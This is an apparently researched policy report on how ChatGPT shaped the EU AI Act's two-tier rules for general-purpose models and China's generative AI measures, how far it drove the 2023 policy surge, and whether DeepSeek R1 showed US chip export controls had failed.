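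Under the Council's text, some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to a general-purpose system that could become part of one. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2022), they would apply only after the Commission had studied the likely effects and specified the details in an implementing act, a type of secondary rule. Developers could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. The governments had thus accepted that the developer of a general-purpose system should bear some responsibility, but had put off deciding what it would have to do.

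Employers objected even to the Council's draft. On 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, the business federation BusinessEurope (2022) published a statement arguing that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach".

### What Parliament added

Parliament had not yet adopted its position, so it had the most freedom to respond to ChatGPT. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* describes an early proposal to classify systems as high-risk if they generate complex text without human oversight. It also reports that other policymakers replied that software that merely generates text was "not risky at all". Neither view suited a chatbot that could both write limericks and rank job applicants.

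Parliament settled on a separate article for "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. This was perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's texts, according to Inside Privacy. Foundation models would not count as high-risk by default, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains, but their developers would have duties of their own. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023).

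Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have to check their training data, involve independent experts in testing, write documentation for companies that built on the model, and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also need safeguards against illegal output and would have to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material they had used for training (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023). The summary requirement, which had no equivalent in the Council's text, addressed a complaint that writers and artists were making about the new generators.

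The Council wanted to regulate systems through a later Commission rule. Parliament wanted to write the duties into the law itself and apply them to a model before anyone had built a product on it. Parliament also did not distinguish between a leading company's largest model and a small one that researchers gave away. Microsoft (2023), in its recommendations to the negotiators, called this a "one-size-fits-all approach" that could shut out open-source developers. It proposed exempting models that nobody had deployed commercially from several duties, including registration. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and had its own reasons to want lighter rules, but OpenAI's commercial models would not have qualified for this exemption.

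### Resistance from Paris, Berlin and Rome

By autumn the negotiators were moving towards stricter rules for more powerful models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy rejected that approach in a joint paper, which proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of statutory duties, according to Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. Breaking a code would at first carry no penalties, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

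In a paper that TechInformed quotes, the three governments argued as a matter of principle that the AI Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". IBM's Christina Montgomery had made much the same case to the US Senate in May. The governments also objected to "un-tested norms", an objection that had some merit because nobody had yet enforced a law on general-purpose models.

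They also had an industrial motive. Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building their own foundation models and hoped to compete with American companies. Parliament's article would have applied to them as well as to OpenAI.

The other governments could not easily outvote France, Germany and Italy. A blocking minority in the Council needs at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population, and these three had almost half, so they needed only one more country. Parliament also wanted a deal before the European elections of June 2024. On the other side, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that people would regard the act as a historic failure if it left out foundation models.

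### Two tiers

On the same day Spain, which now chaired the Council, sent member states a compromise. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) sets out two tiers of duties on "general-purpose AI models", the term that survived into the final act. Every developer would have limited duties, mostly to disclose information, and developers of models with "systemic risk" would have to do more. Companies could show that they complied by following a code of practice approved by the Commission. The compromise therefore included the three governments' codes, but as a way to meet legal duties rather than replace them.

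Under the Spanish text, a model would fall into the upper tier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the figure in President Biden's executive order four weeks earlier, or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept the two tiers, as JD Supra reported, but lowered the compute threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, at roughly twice that amount, so the lower threshold probably brought it into the upper tier. The number of business users became one of several factors for the Commission to consider.

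A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is legally presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also assign a model to the upper tier if it falls below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

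| Text | What it regulated | Duties on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | AI systems, according to their intended use | None specifically |
| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that could become part of a high-risk system | High-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation models of any size | Risk reduction, data checks, expert testing, documentation and registration; for generative models, safeguards against illegal output and a copyright summary |
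| Deal, December 2023 | General-purpose models, in two tiers | For all: documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training content. For systemic risk: also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

The November compromise had required every developer to evaluate its models to a common standard, but the final act required this only for models in the upper tier. Developers of open models below that tier were also exempt from most of the documentation duties, which suited Mistral. Parliament kept the requirement that every developer provide a summary of its training data. The act came into force in August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

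### Did the additions make the law incoherent?

BusinessEurope and the three governments had identified a real inconsistency. Most of the AI Act regulates systems according to their use, with stricter rules for higher-stakes uses, but the upper tier regulates models according to their capability, with training compute as a first approximation. A company might therefore have heavy duties for a model that customers use only to write advertisements. The drafting was also hurried. No institution's original position had contained the upper tier, and negotiators changed its compute threshold by a factor of ten within about ten days.

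The complaint about late amendment is less convincing, because BusinessEurope had made the objection before anyone could have amended the law in response to ChatGPT, and the Council's clause had the same problem. ChatGPT made the inconsistency larger and much harder for legislators to put off addressing. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) also observes that the spread of generative tools strained the act's original risk categories.

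Without the additions, the law would have put duties on companies that lacked the information to fulfil them. If a small company had built a recruitment tool on GPT-4, the Commission's proposal would have required it to document the system and check its data for bias, although only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model. The lower tier corrects this by requiring model developers to give such companies information that helps them comply with the law's use-based rules. The upper tier is meant to address dangers that do not depend on a model's intended use, such as help with cyberattacks.

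Without these chapters, the law's bans and its rules for recruitment, credit and policing would still have applied to products based on language models. But it would have placed few duties on the companies whose models had caused the concern, and member states would probably have faced pressure to reopen it almost at once. An untidy law seems the smaller problem, at least for the lower tier. The upper tier is harder to defend on grounds of coherence, and the case for it depends on whether those wider dangers are real.

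### China's two earlier regulations

China regulated AI one application at a time. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, found that China's first binding rules grew out of the Communist Party's worries about online content. In 2017 the party turned against news apps such as Toutiao, whose algorithms decided what people read. Regulators later broadened their plans after a public outcry over a magazine article about the dangerously tight schedules that apps set for delivery workers.

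The resulting rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They let users turn off personalised recommendations, limited price discrimination and protected workers' rest. They also created a registry in which companies had to file information about algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

Face-swapping videos prompted the next regulation, on what Chinese officials call "deep synthesis". Tencent, a large technology company, had promoted this milder term in place of "deepfakes". The regulation covered synthetic text as well as images and sound, and required labels on content that might mislead the public. Officials finalised it on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release (Sheehan, 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*).

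China already had a rule that nominally covered chatbots, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, decided it was inadequate. The labels it required suit fake videos better than text, and it did not cover services that worked offline. Zou and Zhang report that some Chinese scholars thought existing regulations were sufficient, but they themselves argue that ChatGPT-like models had greatly increased the risks. The CAC published a draft of a new rule on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. Regulators issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August.

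### From the draft to the interim measures

The following comparison relies on English translations. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) translates the April draft, and *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) reproduces an unofficial translation of the final text.

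| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim measures, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
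| Security assessment and registry | Every provider, before launch | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that no other law covered | No fines of its own |
| Services not offered to the public | Unclear | Exempt |

The draft's standards for accuracy were probably impossible to meet. Developers train language models on text from millions of websites and cannot verify all of it, and the models sometimes produce false statements even when their training data are accurate. The final measures instead ask providers to make an effort to ensure accuracy.

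Removing the fines mattered much less. The largest was about $14,500, a trivial sum for Baidu or Alibaba, and regulators could still suspend a service or impose penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

The final measures explicitly exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Commentators disagree about how much this exemption changed the scope. Zou and Zhang think the draft also covered services that were not for the public, and The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* treats the words "to the public" as an addition in the final version. But Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, argue that a widely used English translation misread the draft, which they say always applied only to people offering services to the public.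 The draft's Chinese text already contained those words, which seems to support them. However, the draft never defined "the public", so a company using a model for its own staff could not be sure whether it was covered.

Some changes were stricter on companies. The final text added the duty to report illegal content and required the authorities to take technical measures against foreign services that broke Chinese rules. But it left out a protection for users, the draft's ban on providers profiling them based on what they typed.

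The measures kept the core political requirements. Output must still uphold "Core Socialist Values", and providers are responsible, as producers, for what their systems generate. The measures took the registry from the recommendation rules and the labelling system from the deep-synthesis rules, citing both regulations by name. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding, because officials can reuse it without designing a new disclosure system each time.

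### Why China softened its text

Companies and lawyers had said publicly that nobody could guarantee the truth of data from the open internet. Developers who used open-source models had a further problem because those who released the models often did not disclose the training data. Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting security assessments to services that could influence public opinion, according to Sun and Zeng. The final measures included this limit.

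The CAC had issued the April draft alone, but six other bodies also signed the July text, including the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency. The Future of Privacy Forum saw this as giving the CAC a less prominent role, and The China Project thought the new signatories showed an emphasis on innovation. The July text also cited a law on scientific progress as part of its legal basis and added an article promoting shared computing power and public training data.

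ChatGPT affected both stages of this process. It raised fears that chatbots would spread unwelcome information, which would explain the strict draft. It also showed that American companies were ahead, which would explain why the CAC then gave way. Zou and Zhang report that the legal scholar Liming Wang argued that falling behind technologically was the greatest danger China faced. These explanations are plausible, but they rest mostly on the timing, the list of signatories and the changes in wording, not on any official account of the CAC's reasons.

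### How existing procedures limited the response

Officials in both places added the kinds of rules their institutions were equipped to write. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) supervises online content, so it treated a chatbot mainly as a new kind of publisher. Neither the draft nor the final version of its measures required developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. The EU was already writing a product-safety law, so it responded to public alarm by adding requirements for documentation, evaluation and incident reporting.

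The procedures also determined how fast China and the EU could act. A few Chinese agencies could revise an administrative regulation in three months and call it interim, which left them free to replace it. The EU took a year after ChatGPT's release to reach a political deal, because a majority of Parliament and a large majority of governments had to accept the same text.

The release also came at a convenient point in the European timetable, when the Council had just finished its position but Parliament had not. If Parliament had voted a few months before ChatGPT appeared, negotiators would probably have begun the trilogue with only the Council's clause on general-purpose systems to work from.

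## How much of the 2023 policy burst did ChatGPT cause?

Governments would have regulated AI in 2023 even without ChatGPT, but probably more slowly and with less involvement from presidents and prime ministers. The EU and China, for example, were already working on rules. The Bletchley summit and the White House commitments are much harder to imagine without a chatbot that millions of people had tried.

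Estimates of ChatGPT's effect rely on the dates of earlier drafts, the recollections of people involved, and measurements from before and after the release. The dates are the most reliable evidence, but they mainly help rule out causes.

### What governments would have done anyway

If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, another company might have released a similar chatbot within months and caused much the same alarm. It is therefore more useful to compare the real 2023 with one in which no chatbot reached a mass audience and language models remained a tool for developers and researchers. GPT-4 would still have existed, since OpenAI had trained it before releasing ChatGPT, but few voters would have noticed it.

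Three American policies show how much was under way by November 2022:

- **The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022).** The administration already had a position on present harms, so the civil rights parts of its 2023 executive order would probably have reached agencies in some form. The Blueprint is not evidence that it planned any duties for frontier models.
- **NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023).** Congress had told NIST to write this voluntary guide in a law that took effect in January 2021. NIST published it eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, so anyone who looked only at the publication date could mistake it for a reaction.
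- **The chip controls of October 2022.** The Commerce Department began to require licences for selling the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. Rivalry with China was thus enough to produce binding rules that were costly for American companies, without any public alarm about chatbots.

Without ChatGPT, 2023 would probably still have brought guidance for US agencies, tighter chip controls, a British white paper that relied on existing regulators, and an EU law with the Council's weaker clause on general-purpose systems. It is unlikely that senators would have discussed licences for AI models with a chief executive, or that 28 countries would have met to discuss catastrophic risk. These are guesses, but they are more reliable for policies that already had a published draft.

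### Local officials before and after

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials that happened to fall before and after ChatGPT's release. Both used random samples from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In May and June 2022, 524 officials answered, and a year later 504 answered the same questions.

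| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |

The overall rise of 18 points is much larger than the margin of error for samples of this size. A change in the sample's party mix does not explain it, because the 2023 sample had slightly more Republicans, who were less keen on regulation. It is less certain that the jump was larger among Republicans, since the difference between the two parties' changes was not statistically significant.

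Officials became more supportive of regulation in general, but Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in support for any specific policy, such as stronger antitrust rules or a tax on robots. Changes in support for specific policies were harder to detect, however, because each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, whereas everyone answered the general question. Officials' expectations of AI's effects between 2025 and 2050 also did not change significantly, but they became more pessimistic about the longer term. In 2022, 37 percent expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35 percent expected it to be negative. A year later, the figures were 22 and 55 percent.

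Like the senators in Washington, these officials wanted regulation but had not settled on a remedy, which favours people who already have a draft.

Two survey waves cannot isolate ChatGPT's effect, because other events between them may have contributed to any change. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion reached the general public in the second half of 2022, Microsoft and Google launched chatbots in early 2023, and GPT-4 followed in March. The second wave took place in the weeks when Sam Altman testified to the Senate and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. Officials may have been responding more to those warnings than to ChatGPT, although there might have been fewer warnings without it.

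Different people were also surveyed in each wave, so the results can't show that any individual changed their mind. Several earlier waves would have shown whether support was already rising, and a wave in January 2023 would at least have separated the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4. These officials also do not write national policy. Across the two waves, 57 percent thought their own local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

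### News coverage and the people who led the debate

The evidence that ChatGPT drew attention to AI is stronger. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles about AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. At most of the sites, at least half of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT.

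Worry about AI also increased in the coverage. Two researchers each classified 400 sentences about danger, half from before the release and half from after. The share of sentences that described AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. The increase came mainly from sentences about specific misuses, such as fraud, and from vague references to the dangers of AI.

Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim a formal causal link. They found the articles through Google Search, which may favour recent pages, so the sixfold increase may be somewhat exaggerated. Their data also run to the end of May 2023, so some of the alarm they measured came from the pause letter and the hearings. Still, the increase began around the time of ChatGPT's release and much of the coverage named the product, which makes ChatGPT a convincing cause of the attention. This does not establish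 that the attention caused any particular policy.

*Setting the AI Agenda* looks at who made use of such attention in Sweden. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces from 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI, and found 74 that were mainly about it. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14, and campaign groups and other NGOs 10. Academics and people from companies wrote the other four together.

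The number of pieces in the Swedish debate rose sharply from January 2023, and most of the increase was in pieces about short-term risks. None of the politicians or computer scientists wrote about long-term risk. Academics in fields such as mathematics, economics and philosophy were more likely to. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite, not a political one, was steering the debate.

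That conclusion fits the prominence of researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio elsewhere, but it rests on a small sample, and Bruinsma and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The totals for each kind of author cover the whole period from 2000, so they cannot show whether ChatGPT changed who led the debate. Newspaper opinion pages also suit academics, whereas politicians have other ways to exert influence. The most important rules for Sweden were in any case being negotiated in Brussels.

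### Counting bills, laws and mentions

The usual evidence for a burst of policy is a count of bills or laws. Many of these counts come from the yearly AI index published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The table combines figures from HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) with an alternative count of federal bills.

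| What was counted | Totals |
|---|---|
| US federal bills, as given by Hatz and colleagues | 88 in 2022; 181 in 2023 |
| US federal bills, as given by Stanford HAI | 171 in 2023; 221 in 2024 |
| US state laws | 49 in 2023; 131 in 2024; 150 in 2025 |
| US federal regulations | 25 in 2023; 59 in 2024; 58 in 2025 |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 in 2022; 131 in 2023; 102 in 2025 |
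| National laws in 116 countries and territories | More than 40 in 2022; 30 in 2023; 40 in 2024 |
| Legislative sessions that mentioned AI, in 75 countries and territories | 1,557 in 2023; 1,889 in 2024 |

Trackers' counts differ because they search different texts and apply different rules. Stanford HAI mostly looks for the phrase "artificial intelligence", but its 2025 edition also added state measures from another tracker that lacked the phrase. It counted 49 state laws in 2023, while Hatz and colleagues cite a count of 14, out of 191 bills. Stanford HAI also changes its methods between editions. In 2025 it dropped some countries whose databases it could no longer search, and in 2026 it counted national laws only for the G20 group of large economies, so the longer series of national laws cannot be extended to 2025. The 2026 edition also does not continue the count of legislative mentions.

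Counts also weight every item equally. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems counts as one law, and so does a 2024 Massachusetts law that provided $1.26 billion for government computing and broadband, of which $25 million was for AI. In the count of mentions, a day-long debate on AI and a passing remark each count once. Spain accounted for 314 of the 1,889 mentions in 2024.

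Federal AI bills doubled in 2023 partly because a new Congress began that January, and members usually introduce more bills in the first year of a Congress than in the second. Comparing whole Congresses avoids this problem. The number of committee reports mentioning AI rose by 84 percent between the 2021–22 and 2023–24 Congresses, so interest clearly increased, though perhaps by less than the count of bills suggests.

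Contrary to the expected pattern, the number of national AI laws passed reached its record in 2022 and fell by at least a quarter in 2023. ChatGPT came out when 2022 was nearly over. Legislatures often pass laws they began writing years earlier, so the 2022 record reflects older concerns about AI, and few of the laws passed in 2023 could have been responses to ChatGPT.

### Why activity kept growing after 2023

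The numbers of state AI laws and federal AI regulations both more than doubled in 2024. The number of federal bills also increased that year, although fewer bills are usually introduced in the second year of a Congress. Only the number of congressional witnesses peaked in 2023 and then declined, as we would expect if a single policy window had opened in late 2022 and closed a year later, and in 2025 it was still more than five times the 2022 figure.

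Part of the explanation is that ChatGPT appeared just before most state legislatures began their 2023 sessions, which left little time to draft, negotiate and pass a new law that year. Legislators were also responding to newer problems. Five states had laws on deepfakes in elections before 2024, and at least a dozen more acted in that election year. ChatGPT may have made legislators more alert to AI, but fake videos of candidates would have worried them anyway.

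Activity may also have settled at a higher level after the surge, as Peters and Hogwood found in other areas of US policy. The AI figures fit this pattern so far, but they cover only three years, while Peters and Hogwood studied decades. Growth in state laws may already be slowing. Most of the increase in 2025 came from Texas, which passed 12 of that year's 150 laws after having no regular legislative session in 2024.

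However, the totals don't measure the direction of policy. Stanford HAI recorded almost as many federal regulations in 2025 as in 2024, but the 2025 count included Donald Trump's order to replace Biden's approach and remove barriers to AI development. The opportunity for a general US law or strict duties on frontier models could therefore have ended while legislators and agencies stayed busy with AI.

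### Which measures the surprise created

The table below gives a judgement of how the surprise of ChatGPT and GPT-4 affected each of the main measures of 2023. It treats the two as one surprise because the evidence rarely separates them. "Created" means the measure would probably not have existed in 2023 or soon after without the surprise. "Enlarged" means the surprise added substantially to something already under way, and "accelerated" means it mainly brought a measure forward.

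| Measure | Effect of the surprise | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's risk framework (January) | Unaffected | High | Congress had ordered it, and NIST had published two drafts |
| British white paper (March) | Unaffected | Medium | Ministers had proposed the same approach in July 2022 |
| Italian order against OpenAI (March) | Created | High | It concerned ChatGPT itself, although the law was older |
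| US Senate hearings and forums (from May) | Enlarged | High | Congress already held hearings on AI, but with far fewer witnesses |
| Chinese measures on generative AI (July) | Created | Medium | Regulators had just finished a rule that nominally covered chatbots |
| White House commitments (July) | Created | Medium | Talks with the companies followed months of public alarm |
| Tighter US chip controls (October) | Unaffected | Medium | They closed gaps in the controls of October 2022 |
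| US executive order, rules for agencies (October) | Accelerated | Medium | An order of 2020 and the Blueprint covered similar ground |
| US executive order, reports from developers (October) | Created | Medium | Its nearest predecessor was the July commitments |
| Bletchley summit and British institute (November) | Created | Medium | Rishi Sunak's interest grew after the releases |
| EU duties on general-purpose models (December) | Enlarged | High | The Council had a weaker clause, but nobody had proposed two tiers |

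ChatGPT's effect is clearest where an earlier draft exists to compare with the final text, or where the measure dealt with ChatGPT directly. For the White House and Bletchley, much of the evidence comes from participants, who may want to present their work as a quick response to a historic moment. The British case also depended heavily on the prime minister, since one less interested in technology might have seen the same chatbot and not called a summit.

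China's measures could reasonably count as accelerated by ChatGPT, since text generators were an obvious next subject for its regulators. But the deep-synthesis rules already covered synthetic text, so without ChatGPT the regulators would have had little reason to write new rules within months.

ChatGPT's effect on the chip controls is uncertain for a different reason. The plan to restrict China's access to advanced chips was older than ChatGPT, but the chatbot's success showed how valuable those chips were. That may have strengthened support for the tighter rules, even if it did not change their purpose.

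All the measures classed as created came from presidents, ministers or regulators who could act without a legislative vote. The EU's AI Act, the one major statute that the surprise changed, was already half-written.

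## Did DeepSeek R1 show that chip export controls had failed?

R1 showed that US export controls had not stopped a well-funded Chinese company from building a model close to the best American ones. It was weaker evidence about how much the controls would slow China later, because DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips delivered before the United States closed the main gap in its rules. Within ten days of the release, people who wanted looser controls and people who wanted tighter ones were both citing R1 to support their positions.

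### Why markets fell a week after the release

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that started out in quantitative trading, released R1 on 20 January 2025. It took nearly a week to become a major story in Western media, according to Goodrich's *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (2025). On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost $589 billion in market value. The Edge Singapore called this the biggest one-day loss in US stock-market history. The previous record, also Nvidia's, was about $279 billion. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

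Anyone could try DeepSeek's chatbot in a free app. DeepSeek also published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets others copy, modify and sell the model. Users could read R1's intermediate steps, whereas OpenAI showed only o1's final answer. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei suspects that showing these steps was one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention.

R1 also performed well against OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that R1 scored 79.8 percent on problems from an American school mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for o1. R1 was slightly behind o1 in competitive programming, and further behind on hard science questions (71.5 percent against 75.7) and short factual questions (30.1 percent against 47). DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and took its scores from OpenAI's reports, so small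 differences between the two models mean little.

Froman (2025) explains in *DeepSeek* that investors worried Nvidia and the American AI industry might be overvalued if a Chinese newcomer could build R1 mostly with less advanced chips. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a comparison a British minister had made about ChatGPT in 2023. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that the Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek depended on American chips. CSIS also expected cheaper training to increase demand for chips, because more organisations could afford AI projects. Microsoft and Meta kept their spending plans after the crash, and share prices partly recovered that week.

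Part of what alarmed investors in January 2025 was a low training cost that DeepSeek had already published in December 2024 with V3, the model on which it built R1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers V3 the real innovation and R1 essentially a replication of o1. Specialists could read about V3's efficiency in late December, but most other people noticed only once they could download an app.

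### What the $5.576 million covered

The famous cost figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek multiplied the number of GPU hours it used (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. It used the same method when it published a cost for R1.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
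| V3: extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final refinement | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1: experimental first version (R1-Zero) | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: training the released version | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$0.294 million** |

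The reported GPU hours are plausible for the equipment DeepSeek described. V3's main training would take about 54 days on 2,048 H800 chips, which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months. The price of $2 per GPU hour is an assumption rather than an amount anyone paid.

DeepSeek warned that the V3 total left out earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. The total also excludes salaries, and it counts chips at an assumed rental price rather than what they cost to buy. Goodrich cites outside estimates closer to $100 million, which include engineering and other accumulated costs. Amodei repeats an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, and he puts their cost at around $1 billion.

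The $5.576 million also covered only V3. DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1, $294,000, in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this is on top of the cost of the base model. Together they come to $5.87 million, which still excludes the earlier research. R1's training took only about 5 percent as many chip hours as V3's, which supports Amodei's guess in January that R1 had been very cheap to make once V3 existed.

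Many people compared DeepSeek's figure for one successful training run with the billions that American companies spend on all their research, staff and equipment. Amodei offered a fairer comparison with his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, V3 cost about a fifth as much.

Amodei argued that even this saving was within the usual trend. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost three or four times less. He also thought V3 was weaker than those models, by roughly as much as halving training spending would weaken a model. From these estimates, he concluded that V3 could have cost about eight times less without being a breakthrough.

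Amodei's conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold guess. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) makes a similar argument, but cites a wide range for algorithmic progress, equivalent to doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months, or multiplying it by 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At the slow end, Amodei's method predicts a saving of less than fourfold, and V3 starts to look unusually cheap. Amodei also ran a direct competitor to DeepSeek and did not disclose Sonnet's exact cost. But even on the less favourable assumptions, DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend and nowhere near a thousand times cheaper than its rivals.

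### Which chips DeepSeek could buy legally

The export controls of 7 October 2022 defined restricted chips by both their raw performance and their interconnect speed, the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. The H800 was essentially an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, with slower connections, and Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

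The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, announced a revision on 17 October 2023. According to CSET, BIS dropped interconnect speed, the measure Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around. According to BIS's summary, a chip would need a licence if it exceeded either the existing performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly its performance relative to its size. The density test would stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to get the same power. Officials said the revision would cover the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported.

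| Nvidia chip | October 2022 rule | October 2023 revision | What DeepSeek had |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Licence needed | Licence needed | 10,000, bought in 2021 |
| H100 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Some, according to unconfirmed reports |
| H800 | No licence needed | Licence needed | At least 2,048, used to train V3 |
| H20 | Not yet on sale | No licence needed as of January 2025 | Some, according to unconfirmed reports |

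DeepSeek therefore had about a year to buy H800s legally. Nvidia confirmed that the H800s used for R1 had arrived before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024, a year after BIS closed the gap, but the ban on new sales did not take away the chips DeepSeek already owned.

The controls were also likely to have a delayed effect because of the time between chip generations. A new generation takes two to three years to develop and reach customers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the controls. In January 2025 Nvidia had only recently begun delivering Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, so a Chinese company with H800s was still competing mostly against models trained on similar chips. The difference between their chips was supposed to grow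 as American companies bought newer ones and China's older stock wore out.

R1 is therefore stronger evidence against the 2022 rule than against the version in force when DeepSeek released the model. Goodrich thinks that if the Biden administration had acted sooner, DeepSeek might have had to train R1 on its older A100s, which would have been slower and harder.

### Did the controls make DeepSeek more efficient?

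Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have accelerated Chinese AI by forcing engineers to use their limited chips more efficiently, while American companies could solve problems by buying more. It also argues that China will inevitably learn to make leading chips itself, and will then have both plentiful hardware and the efficient methods it developed under the controls.

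The best evidence for this argument is in the technical details of V3. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange results, and slow connections, which were the H800's weakness, leave them waiting for one another. DeepSeek wrote software that made the chips calculate and communicate at the same time, so they spent very little time waiting. Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist quoted by Froman, says DeepSeek could have avoided this low-level programming with better hardware.

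Other savings had less to do with the controls. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a small unit of text. DeepSeek had already tried this design in its previous model. It also trained V3 with less precise numbers, which take up less memory. Both methods save money on any chip, so a company would have good reason to use them even without a shortage.

Amodei did not think the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. He estimated that if DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, as reported, it had a third to a half as many chips as the major American AI companies and was not much more constrained than they were. The Foundation for American Innovation accepted that DeepSeek had been forced to look for tricks, but said nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90 percent of their computing power to become more inventive.

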